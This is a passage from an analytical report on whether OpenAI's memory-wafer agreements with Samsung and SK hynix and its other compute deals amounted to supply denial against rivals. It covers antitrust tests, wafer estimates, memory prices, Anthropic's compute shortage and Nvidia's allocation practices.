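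### The legal test for predatory buying

American courts have dealt with an accusation much like supply denial. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2007, a Washington state sawmill called Ross-Simmons claimed that Weyerhaeuser, a large lumber company, had put it out of business by buying more alder logs than it needed and paying more than necessary for them. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Equates Buyer-Side "Predatory" Buying with Seller-Side Predatory Pricing* (2007) recounts that Weyerhaeuser had 65% of the market for those logs but only 3% of the market for hardwood lumber. According to the US Justice Department's brief, log prices rose between 1998 and 2001 while lumber prices fell, and a net 27 alder sawmills in the Pacific Northwest closed.

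The trial judge told the jury that either practice could be illegal if Weyerhaeuser's purpose was to keep Ross-Simmons from getting logs at a fair price. That instruction is close to the definition of supply denial. The jury found for the sawmill and awarded $26 million, which the court tripled to about $79 million.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict. It reasoned that companies have many legitimate reasons to bid high for supplies, and that a loose rule would discourage them from competing. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Suits* quotes the stricter test the court adopted. The accuser must prove that the high bidding raised the cost of the buyer's product above the revenue from selling it. It must also prove "a dangerous probability" that the buyer will recoup its losses by using its power over suppliers once competitors are gone. Ross-Simmons conceded that it could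 not meet this test.

In *The Corner Newsletter*, published by the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, Colville (2026) applied the idea of predatory bidding to OpenAI's memory letters. Sandeep Vaheesan, the group's legal director, thought stockpiling raw wafers to restrict supply could raise legal concerns. Colville acknowledged that OpenAI had an ordinary interest in reserving memory during a shortage, and wrote in February 2026 that no competition regulator had announced plans to investigate.

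To prove that OpenAI sells below cost, an accuser would have to show that bidding for memory had pushed the cost of the product above its revenue. OpenAI's overall loss wouldn't prove this, because much of it comes from research. If OpenAI spends $60 to provide a service that it sells for $100, its memory purchases would have to add more than $40 to that cost. Letters that obliged OpenAI to buy nothing might not have added anything.

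It would also be hard to prove that OpenAI could recoup its losses. Once its rivals had given up, OpenAI would need enough power over Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to force memory prices down. Google, Meta and the makers of phones and computers would have to stop buying large amounts of memory.

The Weyerhaeuser test can also clear a company that is plainly denying supply. In the earlier example of overbuying, the large company sold 40 units of its product for $1,800, at a total cost of $550 including the input it threw away. A court applying the test would find no sales below cost, even though the company's only reason for the purchase was to hurt its rivals.

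The Supreme Court left open whether a different test should apply when a company bids up an input to weaken rivals in the market for the finished product. That is the more natural accusation against OpenAI, whose alleged aim was to hold back other AI companies. Arnold & Porter thought the court's reasoning strongly suggested that the same test would apply. If so, a plaintiff could be right about OpenAI's motive and still lose, so the lack of an announced investigation is only weak evidence that the accusation is false.

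### The records that would help most

Reading the contracts would settle several questions in the table, including whether OpenAI can cancel, whether it may sublet and whether a supplier may serve its rivals. Some contracts could become public when OpenAI first sells shares on the stock market, in an initial public offering (IPO). For an IPO, a company publishes a prospectus describing its finances and risks, and files important contracts as exhibits.

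OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026), but no public prospectus appears to have followed by early December. Altman said in September that the company would not rush to list its shares (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). The new target is the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

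OpenAI's partners have already had to file some contracts publicly, including the AMD agreement and a redacted version of CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI. CoreWeave (2025) valued its three deals with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion in total. That is only about 3% of the $665 billion in purchase commitments, so the Oracle and Microsoft contracts would be far more useful. Redactions could make those less useful too, as they did when AMD withheld the vesting schedule for OpenAI's warrant.

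Records of how much of the available capacity was running, and when, would directly test the claim that machines sat idle. The records would have to separate finished machines from those still waiting for power. Epoch AI's estimates of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and customers do not measure how much capacity was idle. Sublease terms would show the price OpenAI would accept for spare capacity and any limits on who could rent it. A lease open to any customer at the market rate would be strong evidence against supply denial, at least for that site.

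Board papers could contain the private forecasts. They might also show whether Altman and Friar disagreed about whether OpenAI could pay for its future computing contracts if growth did not pick up again. In April 2026, the two jointly dismissed reports of this friction as "ridiculous". Their denial is little evidence either way, because executives preparing for an IPO would probably deny a damaging report whether or not it was true. Rolfes took it as a sign that the reports were close to accurate, arguing that healthy companies do not need to say such things. The forecasts that Friar presented to the board would be much better evidence than the denial.

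Court cases can bring such papers out through discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. The most promising case was Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company he co-founded. Brockman gave his $50 billion figure there under oath, and said that computing had cost only about $30 million in 2017. His testimony supports the view that OpenAI's spending is real, but a spending total does not show whether the company had ordered more than it expected to use. Musk sued over a different matter, claiming that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company, as The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) explains. The trial does not appear to have produced any board papers on the size of the computing orders. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury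 rejected Musk's claims in May.

A separate antitrust suit against OpenAI by Musk's company SpaceXAI was still pending in September. It concerns Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices, so it is unlikely to produce evidence about memory or data centers. The court has already refused to let OpenAI see SpaceXAI's settlement with Apple because it found the document irrelevant, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

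A lawsuit against the memory makers may be a better source. In November 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss a complaint that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had colluded to raise DRAM prices. The plaintiffs allege that the three companies held back production and moved supply from consumer products to high-bandwidth memory. They could plausibly ask for the OpenAI letters, since the companies might cite OpenAI's demand to explain the shortage. According to TechSpot, the evidence includes a customer's report that all three makers began sending buyers nearly identical questionnaires about how they planned to use the DRAM they ordered. If OpenAI filled one in, its private answers could show whether it expected to use the memory.

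## Whether OpenAI reserved more memory than it could use

Outsiders have not seen OpenAI's private forecasts, but they can estimate how much memory its planned data centers would hold and compare that with the target in its agreements with Samsung and SK hynix. If the target is far more than OpenAI could install, the accusation of supply denial becomes more plausible. The comparison depends mostly on how much OpenAI hopes to build around 2030.

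### What the three companies agreed

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced that Samsung and SK hynix intended to expand their output of advanced memory, with a goal of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. It gave no price, starting date or duration. More than a year later, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) still described the number as "a production target, not a binding order".

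The only date came from Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president. Burch quotes him as saying in October 2025 that OpenAI was "seeking to order 900,000 semiconductor wafers in 2029". Taken literally, that means 900,000 wafers over the year, or 75,000 a month. Burch assumes the 900,000 is a monthly figure, which matches OpenAI's wording, though Kim's remark leaves some doubt.

Samsung and SK hynix could not have met the target of 900,000 wafers a month in 2025 without dropping most of their other customers. Burch put their capacity in February 2026 at about 680,000 and 620,000 wafers a month, so the target would have been 69% of their combined output. Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* (2026) reported that the industry's wafer starts were growing by only 6% to 8% a year. At 7%, the two companies would add just under 300,000 wafers a month by early 2029. They would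 have to divert the other 600,000 from existing customers or expand much faster.

The target was also too large to be met with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone any time soon. According to Korean newspapers cited in TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*, the target was more than double the world's HBM capacity, and SK hynix could make HBM from about 160,000 wafers a month. Samsung was also expected to supply graphics memory and low-power DRAM.

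Published estimates of OpenAI's share of world DRAM output range from 40% to 57%. They all start from 900,000 wafers a month, so they must use different totals for world output. A 40% share implies a total of 2.25 million wafers a month, and 57% implies 1.58 million. The smaller total looks too low because Samsung and SK hynix make 1.3 million wafers a month, which would leave only 280,000 for Micron and every other producer.

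Revenue figures give a rough check on the 57% estimate. Samsung and SK hynix earned about 64% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. If they also made about 64% of DRAM wafers, the world total would be about 2 million a month and OpenAI's share about 45%. The 57% estimate probably leaves out some producers or uses an older count of capacity.

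None of these percentages describes memory that OpenAI has received. TrendForce (2025) reported an estimate that all AI companies together would take 20% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2026. If world output grew by 7% a year from 2.25 million wafers, 900,000 wafers would be about a third of it by early 2029.

### Checking the calculation

Burch made the most detailed case that OpenAI was buying too much. She assumed it would receive 900,000 wafers a month for just one year, 10.8 million in all, and compared this with the memory needed for 10 GW of Stargate data centers. She estimated from the power draw of Nvidia's racks that 10 GW would run 3 million circuit boards, each with two Nvidia B200 processors and one CPU, a general-purpose chip that helps run them.

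Each processor carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, which takes about 15% of a wafer, so a board's two processors need 30%. The board's 480 gigabytes of low-power DRAM takes another 20%. A board therefore needs half a wafer, and 3 million boards need 1.5 million wafers. Burch published a figure of 3 million wafers because she multiplied the half wafer by 6 million processors instead of 3 million boards.

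Correcting the mistake strengthens Burch's argument, because OpenAI would then need 14% of the year's wafers instead of 28%. The corrected figure also fits an independent estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, needs about 170,000 DRAM wafers. Burch's corrected inputs give 150,000.

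The table compares several estimates of OpenAI's total need with the 10.8 million wafers that one year at the target rate would provide.

| Assumption | Wafers needed | Share of 10.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW, as Burch published it | 3.0 million | 28% |
| 10 GW, corrected | 1.5 million | 14% |
| 10 GW, corrected, with HBM using more silicon | 2.5 million | 23% |
| 10 GW of Rubin chips | 1.7 million | 16% |
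| 30 GW of Rubin chips | 5.1 million | 47% |
| 52 GW of Rubin chips | 8.8 million | 82% |

Burch may have underestimated how much silicon HBM uses. Her inputs imply that a gigabyte of HBM uses slightly less than twice the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary memory, while TrendForce put the ratio at four. At TrendForce's ratio, a board would need 84% of a wafer, and 10 GW would need 2.5 million wafers.

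Newer chips also carry more memory. According to Introl's *The AI Memory Supercycle*, a Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes, 50% more than a B200. The memory needed per gigawatt grows by less than 50% because newer chips draw more power, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them. Dylan Patel's figure already accounts for this.

If OpenAI had 30 GW of Rubin chips by 2030, it would need 5.1 million wafers, which Samsung and SK hynix would produce in less than six months at the target rate. The need could be smaller, because Dylan Patel counts only the power the servers draw, and a site needs 20% to 30% more for cooling and other losses. Production is also improving. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* says that Samsung's most advanced process gets about 70% more memory from each wafer than the older process in Burch's low-power DRAM example.

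Other changes would increase the need for memory. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reported that data centers running AI agents were moving from about one CPU for every four AI processors toward equal numbers. CPUs need their own memory, and the boards in Burch's estimate have only one CPU for every two AI processors. Equal numbers would double the CPUs and their memory, which would raise her corrected figure for 10 GW from 1.5 million wafers to 2.1 million.

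The surplus almost disappears if OpenAI builds 30 GW, HBM takes four times as much silicon as ordinary memory, and a gigawatt runs as many newer processors as older ones. OpenAI would then need 10.4 million wafers, or 97% of one year's output at the target. This estimate is probably much too high because newer processors draw more power, and it is about twice the estimate based on Dylan Patel's figure.

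Assuming only a single year of deliveries also favors OpenAI, because memory makers don't build factories for one year of orders. If deliveries rose steadily from zero at the start of 2026 to 900,000 wafers a month at the end of 2029, they would total 21.6 million wafers. OpenAI would then use less than half of them even under the extreme estimate, and 30 GW of Rubin chips would use 24%. But if Kim meant 900,000 wafers for all of 2029, that year's supply would equip only about 5 GW, and OpenAI might have asked for too little.

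OpenAI would therefore have surplus memory under most reasonable assumptions about 30 GW, but almost none if it was planning a much larger buildout. Altman has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about 737,000 wafers a month. Dylan Patel thought this was physically possible. He estimated that by 2030 the world will have enough of the most advanced chipmaking machines to produce 200 GW of AI chips a year, so OpenAI would need about a quarter of that capacity.

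Paying for 52 GW would be harder. Dylan Patel put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, so the total would be $2.6 trillion a year, or 52 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026. A target of 900,000 wafers makes some sense as a forecast by someone who believed in Altman's largest ambition, but it was far more than OpenAI had the money to build.

It is also unclear which machines the target covers. Nvidia and AMD buy memory for the processors they sell, so OpenAI may need to arrange its own supply only for the chips it is designing with Broadcom. The 10 GW planned with Broadcom would need about 1.7 million wafers if those chips used as much memory as Rubin. If OpenAI meant the target to cover only the Broadcom chips, the surplus would be very large. If Samsung and SK hynix counted all the memory that would end up in OpenAI's data centers, Nvidia's orders already included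 part of the 900,000.

### Blocking AI on personal devices

AI that runs on people's own phones and computers threatens OpenAI's business, which is why Burch suspects the company wants to keep memory out of those devices. She cites research finding that the best freely downloadable models were about three months behind the leading ones in 2025, and that people could match a leading model's performance on consumer hardware about a year after its release. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, has called AI on personal devices the biggest threat to data centers.

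Engineers can also fit models into less memory by storing each parameter, a number the model learns in training, less precisely and by removing connections that contribute little to the result. Burch estimates that the two methods together could let a device hold a model eight times as large. An iPhone might then run a model with about 5 billion parameters, and the best phones of 2025 might run one with about 14 billion. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more, so phones mainly threaten OpenAI's simpler work.

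The shortage has hurt device makers, as her theory predicts, but any severe memory shortage would do this, regardless of who caused it or why. She expected basic phones that used to have 8 gigabytes of memory to come with 4. Dylan Patel said yearly smartphone sales had fallen from 1.4 billion to about 1.1 billion, and his firm projected they could drop to 800 million in 2026.

The cost to OpenAI counts against the theory. Memory will account for about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). At that share, a gigawatt of capacity costing $50 billion would include $15 billion of memory. If OpenAI's purchases raised memory prices by just 10%, equipping 10 GW would cost $15 billion more. OpenAI and its suppliers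 would bear that cost, although rivals would share the benefit.

Altman has come close to endorsing part of Burch's premise. In an October 2026 interview on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, he said it was "quite terrible" for so much of the world's limited DRAM to sit in people's computers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* reports that he was talking about running freely available models at home, the use Burch thinks OpenAI wants to prevent. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments* reports that, after a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context and that he wanted there to be enough memory for everyone.

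The remark is weak evidence for a plot. Altman argued that memory in a data center serves many people and sits idle less often, which a data center customer would naturally believe during a shortage. Someone secretly trying to deprive home users of memory would have had good reason not to say this on a podcast. OpenAI has also helped people run AI locally. Its speech recognition model, Whisper, works without an internet connection, and Burch describes it as a standard choice for transcription on personal devices.

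### Why memory became so expensive

Memory prices were already rising when OpenAI signed the agreements. Burch reports that the storage company Sandisk raised prices by 10% in early September 2025, and that Micron raised its prices by 30% within the next two weeks. In August, Sandisk's finance chief had told investors that customers sometimes wanted products the company did not have. When the agreements were new, TrendForce warned that they could prolong an existing "uptrend" in prices.

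Prices rose much faster afterward. The price of a typical 32-gigabyte desktop memory kit more than doubled between July and the end of 2025, and Samsung stopped quoting prices for some DRAM in November because it could not promise to meet new demand. By early December, the industry's inventories had fallen from nine and a half weeks of supply in July to three. Burch found that DRAM prices had risen by more than 600% by February 2026.

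Much of that increase was in the spot market, where buyers without long contracts compete for available supply. Contract prices give a better idea of what big customers were paying. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for low-power DRAM had a little more than tripled since early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI's consumption was too small to explain this. Its data centers drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that tripled again in 2026, the 3.8 GW of new machines would need about 570,000 wafers, or only 2% of the world's annual output of 27 million. Other AI buyers used far more. TrendForce cited an estimate that the private clouds of Meta and Apple, together with China's domestic market, would need 800 petabytes of fast memory in 2026. That is 800 million gigabytes, enough HBM for more than 4 million B200 processors.

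Supply was slow to respond because memory makers had lost money in 2023 and had hardly built any new factories since. Dylan Patel blamed much of the shortage on this lack of construction. Reasoning models need more fast memory because they have to hold the long texts they work through, and his firm had been warning about this demand since 2024. He said the extra demand took about a year to affect prices, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. Because a factory takes two years to build, he expected little relief before late 2027 or 2028.

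OpenAI may still have made the shortage worse by setting off the panic buying that Tom described, even though the figure was only a target. That could explain some of the acceleration in October and November. But the large cloud companies were setting their 2026 data center budgets in the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Storage chips were outside the 900,000-wafer target, but their prices also rose by more than 500%. If OpenAI's agreements had been the main cause of the price increases, storage prices should have risen much less than DRAM prices. The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers moved some storage production over to DRAM, so a panic about DRAM could have spread to storage.

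OpenAI probably helped push up memory prices in late 2025, but demand from the whole industry has kept them high. If panic over the agreements had been the main cause, prices should have eased as buyers learned that the agreements weren't binding. Instead, TechInsights found that prices in the second quarter of 2026 were still above forecasts. According to Jie, TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise by another 121% in 2027, partly because customers were moving to more expensive types.

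### Altman's return to Seoul

Samsung and SK hynix do not appear to have announced a binding sale to OpenAI in the year after they signed the agreements, though both sold a great deal of memory during that time. In late October 2026, Samsung said it had sold its entire 2027 supply of HBM. SK hynix said customers had effectively accounted for its production through 2029, although Jie notes that this combined firm contracts with amounts still under negotiation. SK hynix's head of HBM sales said customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply.

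Altman returned to South Korea on October 31. *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens* (Wang, 2026) connected the visit to tightening memory supplies. Altman spoke to about 50 Samsung executives at a training center south of Seoul, then had lunch with SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, and executives from SK hynix. The Samsung event was officially a seminar on how AI would change management, but the head of Samsung's chip division attended, and Altman brought OpenAI's vice president of hardware, Richard Ho.

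None of the companies announced a new memory deal, and neither side confirmed discussing prices or investment. TechRadar considered an attempt to get more memory a reasonable but not certain interpretation of the trip. Two days before the trip, the podcast had released the interview in which Altman complained about scarce supply. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan in September, because demand for its Astra model exceeded its capacity.

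This is hard to reconcile with Tom's prediction that OpenAI would have warehouses full of spare memory. OpenAI was turning away paying customers, and its chief executive was visiting both memory makers when buyers had few other suppliers. The evidence is less useful for judging what OpenAI wanted for 2029, since the company could be short of memory now and still have asked for too much later.

### What the agreements suggest about motive

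The strongest evidence for supply denial is the size of the target, which was far above what OpenAI needed for the machines it had announced. The terms of the agreements are evidence against it, because they did not require the suppliers to hold memory back. They also set a target for more production, and a buyer hoping to create a shortage would be unlikely to encourage Samsung and SK hynix to build factories.

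Supply denial can't be ruled out, because SK hynix has not said which customers account for its 2029 production and may be keeping some of it for OpenAI without a firm contract. But there is no public evidence of this, and rivals have several years before 2029 to arrange their own supply.

Early reservation better explains OpenAI's target of 900,000 wafers a month if OpenAI expected memory makers to build less than it asked for. Dylan Patel argued that companies in the chip supply chain don't share AI companies' expectations and so build less than those companies want, in some cases only half. A buyer that needed 450,000 wafers a month might then ask for 900,000. Even 450,000 would equip about 32 GW a year, so OpenAI would still have been planning for enormous growth. But it could have asked for the other 450,000 without wanting them or caring whether its rivals got them.

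However, the agreements were not a very effective way to secure memory. A firm order at October 2025 prices would have been very valuable a few months later. OpenAI may have lacked the cash for one, or the suppliers may have refused to fix a price when they could see the market rising. OpenAI may also have needed its own contract less than it seems, because Nvidia gets memory on better terms than most buyers, according to Tom's Hardware, and can supply it inside finished machines. Still, if OpenAI really expected to need 900,000 wafers a month, it is surprising that it has not announced a firm order for even a small part of them.

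The missing order is easier to reconcile with fundraising than with supply denial. A public target made OpenAI's future look enormous at almost no cost, whether or not it matched the memory OpenAI would use. But a target stated in wafers is an odd way to impress investors. OpenAI put no dollar value on the agreements, and they do not appear in Rolfes's list of its obligations. If OpenAI had mainly wanted a larger headline total, it could have announced the memory's expected cost, which outside analysts had to estimate.

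## Whether rivals went short of chips, sites and power

OpenAI's letters about memory chips left Samsung and SK hynix free to sell to anyone, but a company can also hold back its competitors by reserving processors, buildings or electricity. If OpenAI had done this successfully, its rivals should have struggled to expand in 2026. Anthropic did run short of computing power that year, and OpenAI told its investors about the shortage.

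### The memo to OpenAI's investors

In April 2026 OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to the newsletter writer taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI put its capacity at 1.9 GW in 2025 and planned for 30 GW by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW, and a source said the company could see where another 14 GW would come from. That leaves about 8 GW of the 30 GW unaccounted for.

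OpenAI attributed its lead to buying early. Amodei had accused some competitors of taking reckless risks, and OpenAI replied, in a passage quoted by Quartz, that Anthropic's caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". In the passages journalists have published, OpenAI does not claim to have kept capacity from anyone, but a company that had done so would be unlikely to tell its investors in writing.

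OpenAI told its investors that it expected Anthropic's computing capacity to grow at least fivefold in two years. If OpenAI had placed its orders to deny Anthropic computing power, this estimate implied that the plan wasn't working.

OpenAI also had reason to make the gap look large. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent investors the memo after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, and while Anthropic was considering an IPO. According to Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, Anthropic responded by citing a new supply deal with Google and Broadcom, which it described as part of "our disciplined approach". By OpenAI's figures, its computing lead over Anthropic in 2025 was only about 36%.

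### What Anthropic could get, and at what price

Some signs suggested that Anthropic could not serve everyone who wanted its models. One user, taekim, complained that the company's chatbot, Claude, often went down because of too much demand. Anthropic also limited Mythos to selected partners at first. It gave safety as the reason, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that some observers doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power for a wider release. In its memo, OpenAI directed investors to an analysis by the technology writer Ben Thompson that raised the same possibility. Safety and limited computing power may both have played a part.

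Anthropic's accounts are better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026 it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation from its IPO filing. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of spending on short-term computing commitments, which cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, and $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

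Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so expensive computing did not cause the loss on its own. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term computing contracts.

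The same figures show that Anthropic could get a lot of capacity quickly, but at a high price. It was spending $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year. If short-term capacity cost twice Amodei's estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic was renting between 0.7 and 1 GW this way.

Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a high price can still harm a competitor. But much of the extra money may have gone to another of OpenAI's rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing from SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes Elon Musk's AI business, xAI. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the price at $1.25 billion a month and says that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic counted the deal as a short-term commitment, the deal could account for up to $3.75 billion of the $5 billion.

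Anthropic signed several other large agreements in 2026. It had been running Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips, and had already committed to investing $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, according to The Decoder. It then bought more from both companies and added new suppliers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* (DeepLearning.AI) describes its deal with AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also began leasing dedicated data centers, under a program called Anthropic Direct, to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it.

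| Supplier | Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW, over $100 billion in ten years | InterCapital |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW, starting in 2027 | Quartz |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Forlini |
| AMD | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW, starting in 2027 | *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* |
| Partners in Anthropic Direct | From about September 2026 | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Forlini |

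The deals with Amazon, Google and AMD alone total up to 10.5 GW, more than OpenAI expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2027, although some of that capacity will arrive after that date. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed total commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments. OpenAI's purchase commitments were about $665 billion in March. The two companies may not count the same things, and OpenAI has signed more deals since, but Anthropic was clearly able to place orders on a similar scale.

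Other rivals were better supplied. Google had enough of its own chips to promise some to Anthropic. SpaceX said in its IPO filing that it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models and its customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Meta arranged for roughly 1.6 GW from the developer Crusoe at sites in Texas and Missouri, according to The Next Web's *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*. If OpenAI meant to keep all its rivals short of computing power, it did not succeed, because Google and SpaceX still had some to sell to Anthropic.

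### OpenAI's orders or Anthropic's caution

Much of Anthropic's shortage came from its own forecasts. Amodei deliberately ordered cautiously, and demand then rose far beyond what he planned for. taekim reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April 2026.

Anthropic's shortage came suddenly, judging by those sales and OpenAI's estimates of Anthropic's power capacity. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about $6.4 billion in annualized revenue per gigawatt, well below OpenAI's $10.5 billion, so it was not obviously short of machines. At OpenAI's ratio, $30 billion in revenue would take nearly 3 GW, which OpenAI did not expect Anthropic to have until late 2026. No data center developer could have doubled Anthropic's capacity in three months, even if OpenAI had ordered nothing.

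OpenAI's orders probably made the shortage more expensive to fix. When Anthropic was looking for machines in the spring of 2026, OpenAI was already using or waiting for many that might otherwise have been available, but so were many other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, which would average less than a tenth each.

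The two companies also relied on different chips. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia's processors, while Anthropic was mainly using Google's and Amazon's. OpenAI's orders could still affect Anthropic indirectly, through shared suppliers such as TSMC and the memory makers. Anthropic's own suppliers were a more direct threat. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs". All three have reason to do so, and they could leave Anthropic short whatever OpenAI does.

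By the fall, Anthropic had enough money to buy more computing. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had spent very little of what it had raised, and expected it to need more computing than it had ordered. A company in that position mainly lacks time, so it pays extra for whatever computing is available until its new sites open.

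The shortage also did not stop Anthropic from winning customers. Quartz reported in April that Anthropic's share of American companies' AI spending had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. OpenAI was short of computing too. Brockman said in July that the company had to make "hard decisions" about which models to train and which products to expand, and doubted that this would change soon. If OpenAI had been leaving machines unused to keep them from Anthropic, it was sacrificing its own products without stopping Anthropic's growth.

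### Who decides where Nvidia's chips go

OpenAI cannot hoard Nvidia's processors without Nvidia's cooperation, because Nvidia decides which customers to supply first. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described the rule several times. Robison (2024) reported that he assured investors "we allocate fairly" and said Nvidia tried to avoid "allocating unnecessarily".

Huang said in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia does not raise its prices when demand is high. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder* (2026) explains that a customer's place in the queue depends on when it ordered and whether its data center is ready. Nvidia also looks at customers' forecasts of their own demand, and a customer without a finished site may have to wait, according to SemiWiki.

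Suppose Nvidia can ship 100,000 processors in a month. OpenAI has the oldest order, for 70,000, but has buildings and power for only 40,000. Under Huang's rule, OpenAI would get about 40,000 and the rest would go to customers with later orders whose sites were ready. To take all 70,000, OpenAI would need another building with a power connection, so hoarding chips would be much more expensive.

The rule still favors whoever orders first. If OpenAI had room for all 70,000 processors, its competitors would share only 30,000 that month, even if they offered more money. That would still be early reservation rather than supply denial, unless OpenAI had paid for the extra building only to leave the processors idle.

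All of this relies on Huang's account of his own company. Nvidia owns a large stake in OpenAI and might be tempted to supply it ahead of other customers, and outsiders cannot check the order in which Nvidia ships. But favoring OpenAI too openly would give Nvidia's other large customers, which are already designing their own chips, more reason to switch to them.

Nvidia has itself reserved large quantities of scarce parts. In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that its latest filings showed almost $100 billion in purchase commitments for chip production, memory and packaging, and that SemiAnalysis had reported they would reach $250 billion. He asked whether Nvidia's real advantage was that a competitor with a good chip could not get the parts to build it. Huang agreed that this was something Nvidia could do that was "hard for someone else to do". AI companies that use Nvidia's chips benefit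 from these reservations, while AMD and other chip designers have to compete with Nvidia for parts.

OpenAI could also block its rivals by contract, but no known clause in its largest deals bars a supplier from selling them standard products. Several of the suppliers remain free to sell to its competitors. AMD has signed similar agreements with Meta and Anthropic, and Broadcom and Amazon both supply Anthropic.

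The contract most worth checking may be the one with Cerebras, a much smaller chip company. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion deal with Cerebras and could receive up to 10% of its shares. Cerebras had revenue of only about $510 million in 2025, so OpenAI would have been in a good position to demand restrictions on its other sales. Cerebras also listed a contract with Amazon's cloud business, which shows that OpenAI has not bought all of its output, but OpenAI's contract could still ban sales to particular AI companies.

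### Who reserved the Ohio campus

The clearest case of a company reserving capacity to exclude competitors is Nvidia's role in the Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the company was securing land, power and building shells "exclusively" for data centers that use its chips.

SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, will build and own the site, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 GW and has an option on the remaining 3.75 GW. Nvidia announced that it had also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia will also guarantee parts of OpenAI's lease and power payments and part of the site's later value. The guarantee phases in as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

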